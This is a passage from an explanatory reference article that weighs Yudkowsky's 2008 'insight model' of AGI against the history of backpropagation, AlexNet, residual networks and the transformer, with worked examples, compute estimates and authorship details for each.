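# Were Deep Learning's Advances the Key Insights That Early AI-Risk Writers Expected?

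## What the early writers expected, and what would count as its coming true

The insight model is the expectation that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn and do most of what people can, will come from a small team that finds a few deep ideas and can use them without very large computers. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He set out the model in 2008. AI has advanced a great deal since then, almost entirely through neural networks, and people usually credit four advances: backpropagation, a method for training such networks that became popular in 1986; AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012; residual networks, which made very deep networks trainable in 2015; and the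 transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models. Whether these are the insights Yudkowsky expected depends on what he meant by an insight and on which parts of his expectation have to come true.

### Neural networks, training compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces numbers that represent an answer, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". People choose the network's architecture, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights start out random, and a training program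 adjusts them. The program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer (the error, or loss), and calculates whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network usually does well on examples that weren't used in training.

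Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a transformer, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each item of training data: two to produce the output and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion word fragments, therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

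A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is L = E + a / Cᵇ, where L is the error, C is the training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs of different sizes. The exponent b tends to be small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the removable part of the error by about 11 percent, and halving that part would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Researchers can therefore improve a model by using more compute, which moves it along the curve, or by finding an idea that changes a or b and so gives a better curve. Much of the argument over the insight model is about how much of the field's progress came from each.

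### What Yudkowsky expected

The main texts are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book that MIRI published in 2013. It collects a blog exchange from late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and their in-person debate in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued about "foom", a fast jump in the ability of one AI once it starts improving its own design. Insights mattered to the argument because a single project can race ahead of everyone else only if it has something the others lack. Yudkowsky gave several of his numbers in quick replies, so they are best read as rough estimates.

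Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), described progress in any one field as choppy, with a large insight producing a leap and a long stretch of small improvements following it. A week earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he had defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His standard example is calculus, which is useful even apart from Newton's work on gravity. He contrasted this with an imaginary species that evolves arithmetic piecemeal. The creatures can first add 5 to a number, later they can add 6 to odd numbers, and eventually the special cases cover nearly everything they meet, so general addition would help too little to evolve. He thought evolution mostly works this way but occasionally finds something closer to an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could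 make far more kinds of protein than cells were using it for when it evolved, which made many later adaptations easier. He put the general learning rules that neurons may follow in the same class, and named gradient descent as a candidate.

That definition depends only on how much easier the problems become to solve and how many of them there are. The points about the size of the team and the size of the computer come from other passages.

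For AI, Yudkowsky had mathematical insights in mind. In a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. By architecture he meant the general plan of a mind, as opposed to the facts stored in it. His model example was the Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones depend directly on which. Giving the probability of every combination of thirty yes-or-no variables normally takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a billion. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, a Bayes net needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240. This holds whether the variables are symptoms, engine faults or words in an e-mail.

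At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture general AI arriving as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen from someone else. In this picture, a programming team much like the small general-AI projects of the time gains some new deep insights and combines them with what other scientists have already published. It works in its basement for a while and ends up with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected the first working prototype to draw on many published insights and perhaps some published software, with the team supplying whatever was still missing.

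Yudkowsky guessed that this was "about ten more insights", each comparable to the work on causality by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayes nets. He arrived at the number by comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain with what it could not. He thought one insight was definitely too few, a thousand too many, and a hundred probably too many. He admitted that this was more a sense of the field than something he could quantify. He also had a biological argument that the design of the brain cannot be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, by his reckoning at least nine tenths of that is junk, and some thirty thousand genes have to build the whole body. This is a better argument that the design is short than that it is easy to discover, because a short program can still be very hard to find.

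Yudkowsky gave other figures the same evening. When Hanson objected that one AI would need a great many architectural advantages to outgrow the world, Yudkowsky answered that "one or two" would do. This was an estimate of what a takeoff needs, not of everything the field still had to discover. Later he imagined one group holding five insights while industry published another ten without realising that it mattered who had them. The figures are not quite consistent, but all of them are small.

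Yudkowsky made a bolder guess about hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the processing power of a human brain. In a blog comment of December 2008, Yudkowsky replied that Moravec had probably overshot, and that one could build a mind about as formidable as a human one on a current desktop computer, or maybe even on a desktop from 1996. He thought that evolution had not been all that clever in designing the brain, and that neurons firing about a hundred times a second must force it to use very inefficient methods. He called the guess "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". In his list of positions, he says more cautiously that a well-designed mind does more than a human one with less sensory data and fewer computing operations.

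The guess probably covers learning as well as thinking, since the AI he pictured would start with little built in and learn as it went. A desktop that performs a hundred billion operations a second would need about 160 million years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. This doesn't refute a guess about what the best possible design would need, but it is a bigger problem for the basement scenario, in which the team's first working design has to run on machines the team can afford.

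Yudkowsky also thought AI could come without deep insight. In another post that December, he described programmers with partial insight or none who build a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster, and which then improves itself. He called this the major nightmare scenario, and his list of positions has researchers with "shallow insights" as the default case. He thought a safe AI would require deep insight. By 2011 the team in the basement has deep insights too, and he never really explained the change of emphasis. Finding only shallow ideas behind modern AI would therefore contradict the Jane Street picture, but not everything he wrote.

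Yudkowsky wrote that one outcome would count against him "to some degree", though he thought it less likely than the alternatives. In this scenario, programmers with partial insight build a system that performs many tasks very well but cannot do AI theory. The system either already uses huge amounts of hardware or gains little from more, and they improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability.

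Yudkowsky was also critical of neural networks. He recalled that when asked whether he was using them, he answered "I think emphatically not", and he complained that people admired them precisely because nobody understood how they worked. In the same post he listed several proposals for getting AI without understanding intelligence. One was to calculate how many operations the brain performs in a second, raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer of that speed, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. He conceded that two others, copying the brain from scans and evolving an AI by brute force, would work eventually. He did not concede this about the supercomputer proposal, which looks most like what AI companies later did.

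Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher before turning to economics, argued by contrast in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that most of the value of innovation comes from many small contributions, that powerful architectural insights are rare, and that most AI successes arrive when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. In his view a capable mind consists mainly of content, a huge stock of facts, skills and routines, and a whole economy accumulates content faster than any small project can. At Jane Street he compared the mind to New York, which would not lose many people to a desert city with a better street plan. In 2008 he had pointed out to Yudkowsky that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake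 the world. He expected ideas to leak between teams, as they do in other industries, so that no team would get very far ahead.

### Five claims, and what would count against each

When Hanson asked how often powerful insights turn up, Yudkowsky sensibly answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon people will find them, and in how large a group. The insight model can be divided further, into at least five claims that could be true or false separately. The list is this reference's own, not Yudkowsky's or Hanson's.

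1. The decisive ideas are few. This is the estimate of about ten. If hundreds of contributions of similar size turned out to have carried the field forward, the claim would be wrong.
2. The decisive ideas are general. This follows from the 2008 definition, with its whole range of problems. A method that improved image recognition and nothing else would not qualify.
3. Small teams find them. Besides the basement there is an answer that Yudkowsky gave at Jane Street about government projects: the task is to find bright enough researchers and let them work, and neither "warm bodies" nor "warm computers" will do instead. Discoveries that took hundreds of people, or experiments only a large company could pay for, would tell against him.
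4. They need little compute to use. The desktop guess is the extreme version, and the remark about fewer computing operations is the moderate one. An idea that pays off only in enormous training runs fails this test.
5. They give their finders a lead. The last paragraph of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* has programmers with insights into intelligence gaining "discontinuous advantages" over those without. At Jane Street Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. If rivals can read a paper and catch up within months, there is not much of a lead.

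The basement scenario depends on all five. Someone could accept that the decisive ideas are few and general, and agree with Yudkowsky about how intelligence works, but still reject everything he expected about who would control it. The record so far may also not test his predictions at all. His ten insights were the ones still needed for general AI, so if present methods turn out not to lead there, their history is little evidence of how general AI will arrive.

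An invented case shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Two graduate students find a new way for a network to store what it has seen earlier in its input. On a single rented machine, it saves 5 percent of the training compute on images, speech and text alike. In runs a million times larger, it saves 90 percent. The students publish, and within half a year four large companies have built the method into their models. By the 2008 definition this is a key insight, since it cuts the compute needed for a whole range of problems by up to a factor of ten. It is general, and a small team found it. But nearly all of its value appears on machines the students cannot afford, and they end up with no lead over anybody. A single case cannot show whether the decisive ideas are few, because that depends on how many others there were and how much each contributed.

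The students' story also involves two very different amounts of computing. The first is what it takes to find an idea, including every failed attempt along the way. The second is what it takes to profit from the idea by training a leading model with it and then running that model for customers. Suppose the students used 10¹⁹ operations and a leading model takes 10²⁶. Profiting then takes ten million times as much computing as finding, so people will disagree about whether the same discovery needed a little computing or a lot, depending on which amount they count. For Yudkowsky's team, both amounts have to be small. His remark about warm computers concerns finding the idea, and the desktop guess concerns using it.

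Finding new ideas can also take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 about evenly between serving its users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of that went into research and experiments rather than final training runs. But these are totals for a whole company, and the experiments presumably include much work on getting known ideas to run at scale, so the figures don't show how much compute it took to find any one idea. Estimating that requires looking at particular discoveries and the machines people used to make them.

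## The four advances: how they work, who made them and with what hardware

Seventeen people wrote the four papers that introduced or popularized these advances, and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote two of the papers. The papers describe the networks and training data in enough detail to estimate the compute used for the main results, and three also name hardware.

### Backpropagation

In a network whose inputs connect directly to its output, each input pushes the output up or down by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. The standard example of a task such a network can't do is "exclusive or", where the output should switch on only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the output switches on whenever the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, because the output has to stay off when both inputs are 0. Each weight has to exceed the threshold,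 because either input alone must switch the output on. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, removes the difficulty. It can switch on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtract 2 from the output's sum. A person can set the weights by hand for a problem this small, but getting a network to learn them was hard. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) that researchers had a simple rule that always found working weights for networks without hidden units, if such weights existed, but no equally powerful rule for networks with them. Training examples specify the right output but not what a hidden unit should do. Some researchers therefore designed the hidden units themselves. Others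 used more restricted methods such as the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random and have to settle into equilibrium in two separate phases.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how fast the error rises or falls as that weight changes. The slow way to measure these rates is to nudge one weight, run the network again and compare the errors, which takes a separate run for each weight. Backpropagation computes all the rates in one backward pass through the network, using the chain rule of calculus: if a hidden unit changes twice as fast as a weight, and the output changes three times as fast as the hidden unit, the output changes six times as fast as the weight.

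Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so it has only two weights. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit passes on its sum unchanged. The hidden unit's value is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 2, the error is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5. The backward pass goes as follows.

1. The error changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1.
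2. The output changes with the second weight at a rate of 1, the value of the hidden unit. The error therefore changes with the second weight at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1.
3. The output changes with the hidden unit at a rate of 3, the value of the second weight. The error therefore changes with the hidden unit at a rate of 1 × 3 = 3.
4. The hidden unit changes with the first weight at a rate of 2, the value of the input. The error therefore changes with the first weight at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6.

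We can check the last number by raising the first weight slightly, from 0.5 to 0.501. The output becomes 3.006 and the error about 0.506, so the error rises six times as much as the weight. Gradient descent now moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to its rate. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls to 0.44 and the second to 2.99. The output becomes 2.63, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

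Step 3 saves computation because the program reuses the hidden unit's rate for every weight leading into that unit and for every layer further down. If a hidden unit feeds several others, the program adds up the contributions that come back from each. In a large network, the whole backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards once, whereas nudging each weight in a network with 60 million weights would take 60 million extra runs per example.

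The units of 1986 squeezed their sums into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which adds a factor of y(1 − y) to the chain at every layer. That factor is at most ¼, so ten layers shrink the rates at least 4¹⁰ times, or about a million, unless large weights make up for the loss. As a result, the lowest layers may hardly learn. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

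*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought the method to a wide audience in four pages of *Nature*. David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Hinton at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently. In one demonstration, a network with two hidden units learned to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights into each hidden unit ended up in the ratio 1:2:4 on each side of the middle, with mirrored positions having weights of equal size and opposite sign. The weighted sum of the inputs is therefore zero only when the row is symmetrical.

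A second network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and the same structure. Its input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and its output was the person or people who fitted. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, and the input contained no other information about them. Yet one hidden unit came to distinguish English people from Italian ones, another distinguished the generations, and another distinguished the branches of the family. The authors had expected trouble from local minima, which are settings of the weights where any small change increases the error, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. In practice they rarely encountered this problem, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

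Rumelhart and colleagues do not name the computer they used, but it did not have to be powerful. The family-tree network has 576 weights, not counting the units' thresholds. Training it took 1,500 passes through 100 facts, which comes to about 5 × 10⁸ operations at six operations per weight for each fact. A desktop performing a hundred billion operations a second would finish in about five milliseconds.

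Developers still train the leading language models with backpropagation.

### AlexNet

For two decades backpropagation worked well on many tasks but disappointed people who had hoped to use it to train networks with many layers. Many researchers concluded that such networks were too hard to train from random weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained one with eight layers of weights, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they wrote that success had taken so long because deep networks needed far more labelled data and vastly more computation than anyone had in the 1980s.

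Most computer vision researchers at the time thought that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand, based on a detailed understanding of the task. According to the prologue, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the stated grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered the pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. Earlier labelled collections had mostly held tens of thousands of images. The annual ImageNet contest used a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

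AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that LeCun and others had developed since the 1980s. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the kernel by its weights and adds up the products. For example, sliding the kernel (−1, 1) along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the kernel responds only at the edge between dark and light. AlexNet's kernels were learned through backpropagation rather than chosen by people, and those in the first layer came to respond to edges and stripes at various angles and to blobs of colour.

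An edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture, so the network can use the same kernel everywhere, which takes far fewer weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 150,528 inputs had its own connection to each of its 290,400 outputs, the layer would need about 44 billion weights. After some of the convolutional layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the picture and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The network has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. The whole network has 60 million weights.

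Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most important of their design's unusual features. A ReLU replaces the S-shaped function with max(0, x), which sets negative sums to zero. For positive sums its slope is 1, so it does not shrink the rates in the backward pass. In a test on a smaller network and dataset, ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than tanh, one of the usual S-shaped functions. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs, which others had used before them.

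Their next problem was overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The network had 60 million weights, and 1.2 million images were not enough to prevent it. So they also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and used dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. At every training step, dropout sets the output of each unit in two of the layers to zero with probability one half. A unit then can't rely on particular other units, and has to become useful in many different combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

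The team trained the network on ordinary gaming hardware, two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once, originally to draw the scenes in video games, and convolution consists of such calculations. The network was too big for one card, so the team put half of the kernels on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts the training compute at about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and estimates that an ordinary processor of the time would have needed well over a month. The family-tree network of 1986 had needed less than a billionth of that compute. The team also relied on its own fast GPU code for convolution, which it released.

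In the 2012 contest their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection, so it took much more than a week of computing on two cards. A single network like the one described above had an error of 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily.

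Each trick reduced the error by much less than the total margin. Splitting the network across two cards, which allowed more kernels, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller network on one card. Scaling down a unit's output when its neighbours were very active cut it by another 1.2 points, and overlapping the pooling neighbourhoods cut it by 0.3 points. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's single best guess by about two points. The authors thought they could do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

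Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were Hinton's students at the University of Toronto. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled their result as "the way the dam broke". Within a year or two, most of the vision community had switched to deep networks. In an epilogue to the reprint, the three gave much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years, and called the ImageNet dataset the essential missing ingredient.

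Today's language models make little or no use of convolutional layers, but developers still train these models on GPUs or similar chips, with far more chips working together.

### Residual networks

After AlexNet, networks got deeper. By 2014 the best had around twenty layers. Researchers largely dealt with vanishing gradients in networks of that size by choosing the initial random weights more carefully and using batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them from growing too large or shrinking towards zero. Adding more layers seemed the natural next step.

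He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that this stopped working. They trained two ordinary ("plain") networks on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The deeper network did worse on new images. It also did worse on the images it had trained on, throughout training, so overfitting could not explain the result. They called this the degradation problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a 56-layer plain network likewise had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer one got more than 60 percent of the pictures wrong.

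The deeper network should be able to do at least as well as the shallower one. Copying the 18 trained layers into it and setting the other 16 to pass on their input unchanged would give a 34-layer network with exactly the same error as the 18-layer one. So weights at least that good exist, but gradient descent didn't find them, even when training ran three times as long.

The remedy is to make "pass on the input unchanged" the starting point. The team grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added a shortcut around each block, so that its output became

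y = F(x) + x,

where x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. The layers now only have to learn the difference, or residual, between the output they should produce and the input they already have. If the best output for an input of 5 is 5.1, F has to supply 0.1. If the block has nothing useful to add, its weights only have to shrink towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers of weights to reproduce their input exactly. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation, so the comparison with a plain network of the same size is a fair one. These are the error rates on ImageNet when a network has only one guess:

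| | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts make almost no difference to the final error, though they speed up training at first. Increasing the depth to 34 layers raises the error without shortcuts but lowers it by nearly three percentage points with them.

The same team analysed the backward pass the following year. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, pointed out that when every block adds its input to its result, the output of a late block L equals the output of any earlier block l plus everything the blocks in between have added. By the chain rule, the rates at the earlier block are then

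∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂x_l of the sum of the F's in between),

where E is the error. The 1 comes from the shortcuts. It means that the rates at the late block reach the earlier one directly, however small the weights in between are. Suppose ten blocks each have a slope of 0.1. In a plain network the chain rule multiplies these slopes, and 0.1¹⁰ is one ten-billionth. With shortcuts each factor is 1 + 0.1, and 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6.

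Their experiments fit this account. In a residual network with 110 layers and 54 blocks, they multiplied the signal on every shortcut by 0.5, so the direct path carried only 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, of the original rate. Training failed, with test error above 20 percent, compared with 6.61 percent for the unaltered network. Halving the F's as well gave a test error of 12.35 percent. They also tried shortcuts with their own weights. Those networks could in principle have learned to pass the signal on unchanged, but they had higher training errors, again because training failed to find good weights that exist.

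This doesn't fully explain the original degradation. In 2015 the team checked the backward pass of its plain networks and found that batch normalisation kept the gradients at a healthy size. It therefore thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. It guessed that very deep plain networks might just improve extremely slowly, but left the question open, so the team knew that shortcuts worked before anyone knew exactly why.

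All four authors, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, worked at Microsoft Research. Their largest network for ImageNet had 152 layers. These were much thinner than the layers of VGG-19, a leading 19-layer network from 2014, so the network needed 11.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19. An average over six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent, down from 6.66 percent for the best entry in 2014. Residual networks also won ImageNet's contests for detecting and locating objects and two contests on COCO, another image collection.

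The team used two GPUs for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, it trained the 152-layer network on at most about 154 million images, counting repeats. By the method that Dive into Deep Learning used for AlexNet, that comes to roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16 times AlexNet's total. The 2016 follow-up included a 200-layer network that took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs. The team's computing resources were limited, even though it worked in a large company's laboratory. In 2015 it chose a type of block that needed less computation in order to limit training time, and in 2016 it stopped a set of ImageNet experiments for lack of resources.

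In 2015, a residual network with 1,202 layers learned its CIFAR-10 training pictures almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than a 110-layer network, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. In a follow-up paper, they rearranged the operations inside the blocks so that nothing interfered with the shortcuts, which cut the test error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61 to 4.92 percent.

Published designs for large language models still add each layer's output to its input, sometimes in a modified form.

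### The transformer

The transformer began as a design for machine translation. In 2017 most leading translation systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers, called its state. Each new state is calculated from the current word and the previous state, so the network can't begin on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. This wastes much of a GPU, which is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. A program can process several sentences side by side, but with long texts it soon runs out of memory. Recurrent networks also have difficulty connecting distant words. If the first word of a sentence matters for the fiftieth, the information has to survive 49 updates of the state, and during training the corrections have to survive the same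 steps in reverse.

Many translation systems already used a recurrent network with an added part called attention, which let the network refer back to any word of the original sentence. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the attention.

Attention works with three lists of numbers for each word, all calculated from the word's current representation with learned weights. The query represents what the word needs from others, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. In one formula,

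Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each word's query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives a score for each pair of words. Softmax turns a word's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

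One example is the word "it" in "The cat left the mat because it was hungry". For simplicity, the only candidates here are "cat" and "mat", and all the numbers are invented.

1. The query of "it" is (2, 0, 0, 1). The key of "cat" is (2, 1, 0, 0) and that of "mat" is (0, 1, 1, 0).
2. The score for "cat" is 2×2 + 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 4. The score for "mat" is 0.
3. Each key has four numbers, so both scores are divided by √4 = 2, which leaves 2 and 0.
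4. Softmax gives "cat" a share of e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, and "mat" the remaining 0.12.
5. If the value of "cat" is (1, 0) and that of "mat" is (0, 1), the result for "it" is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12).

The new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the cat. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a useful range. If the numbers in queries and keys are random with a typical size of 1, scores have a typical size of √d, which is 8 for the keys of length 64 in the original transformer. A lead of 8 would give one word a share of more than 99.9 percent. Small changes to the weights would then have almost no effect on the result, so the network would learn very slowly.

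The calculation for "it" doesn't depend on the result for any other word in the same layer, so a GPU can process all the words at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. Any two words are also only one step apart. The layers still have to run in order, but each half of the network had only six, whereas a text can have thousands of words. During training, the network can also predict every word of the translation in parallel, because the correct translation is already known. A mask sets the shares of all later words to zero so that the network can't copy the answer. When it translates a new sentence, it still writes one word at a time.

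The number of pairs, however, grows with the square of the length. For n words, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer needs on the order of nd². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, the attention layer needs about 1.3 million operations and the recurrent layer about 13 million. At 10,000 words, the attention layer needs roughly twenty times as many operations as the recurrent layer.

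The design combines attention with older parts. Each layer runs eight sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words. A version with a single head scored 0.9 points lower on the translation scale described below. Since attention ignores word order, the team added numbers to each word's representation that encode its position. After attention, each representation passes through a small ordinary network with ReLUs. A residual shortcut runs around each attention step and each of these small networks, dropout limits overfitting, and backpropagation computes the gradients.

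All eight authors worked at Google, one of them while a student at the University of Toronto. They listed themselves as equal contributors, in random order, and described each person's work in a footnote. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions of the model. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the treatment of word positions. Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants". Llion Jones wrote the first code base, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built the software that replaced it and sped up the research.

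They trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, a type made for data centres. The smaller version took 12 hours to train. The larger one took three and a half days and, by their estimate, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. From English to German, the larger version scored 28.4, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, a combination of several models that had taken more compute to train. From English to French it scored 41.8, against 41.29 for the best earlier combination. To test whether the design worked on other tasks, the team also trained it to analyse the grammar of English sentences. With little tuning, it beat all but one of the systems they compared it with.

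The final run was only part of the computing. Vaswani and colleagues list results for 18 variants of the smaller version, with different numbers of heads, layers and so on. At half a day each, these would have taken the machine about nine days, and Parmar's countless other variants would have added to that.

The leading open-weight language models are still transformers, although many developers replace some of the attention layers with variants that need less computation on long texts.

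### The four advances compared

How long an idea took to have a wide effect depends on what counts as a wide effect. According to the podcast *Machine Learning*, in its introduction to an interview with Hinton, backpropagation came into widespread use in the mid-1980s, but deep networks re-emerged only in 2012. The table's count for backpropagation ends in 2012, when the method first changed a large field outside neural network research. The count for residual networks ends with their use in the transformer. The transformer has two figures because language researchers took it up within about a year, in models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, while most of the public first met it in ChatGPT in late 2022.

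The compute figures are for single training runs and leave out the experiments that came before them. Training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as much compute as training the larger of the 2017 transformers.

| Advance | Authors | Training hardware and compute | Years to wide effect | What else had to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | 3 | Unnamed computer; about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for the family-tree network | 26 | Gradient descent and digital computers; for the wide effect, also GPUs and large labelled datasets |
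| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | Two gaming GPUs for 5–6 days; about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for one network | 1–2 | Backpropagation, convolutional networks, ReLUs, ImageNet, programmable GPUs |
| Residual networks (2015) | 4 | Two GPUs for CIFAR-10; about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 152-layer ImageNet network | About 2 | Deep convolutional networks, batch normalisation, better initial weights, ImageNet, GPUs |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | Eight data-centre GPUs for 3.5 days; about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 in research, 5 among the public | Attention, residual shortcuts, dropout, millions of translated sentence pairs, faster GPUs |

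## The view that these advances were the expected insights

At first sight, the four advances are close to what Yudkowsky described. Teams of three to eight people made them, using computers that a well-funded university department could have bought, and the main idea of each can be written very briefly. Backpropagation is the chain rule, applied from the output backwards. A residual block is y = F(x) + x. Attention is one formula, which a programmer can write in a few lines of code. AlexNet fits less well because its developers mostly combined existing parts, but the part they ranked as most important was the function max(0, x).

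The ideas also worked far outside the tasks people designed them for. Researchers first built the transformer for translation, and within a few years they were using it to write text and computer code, recognise images and transcribe speech. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also relies on attention, and backpropagation trains all of these networks. If an insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, these ideas are among the best examples.

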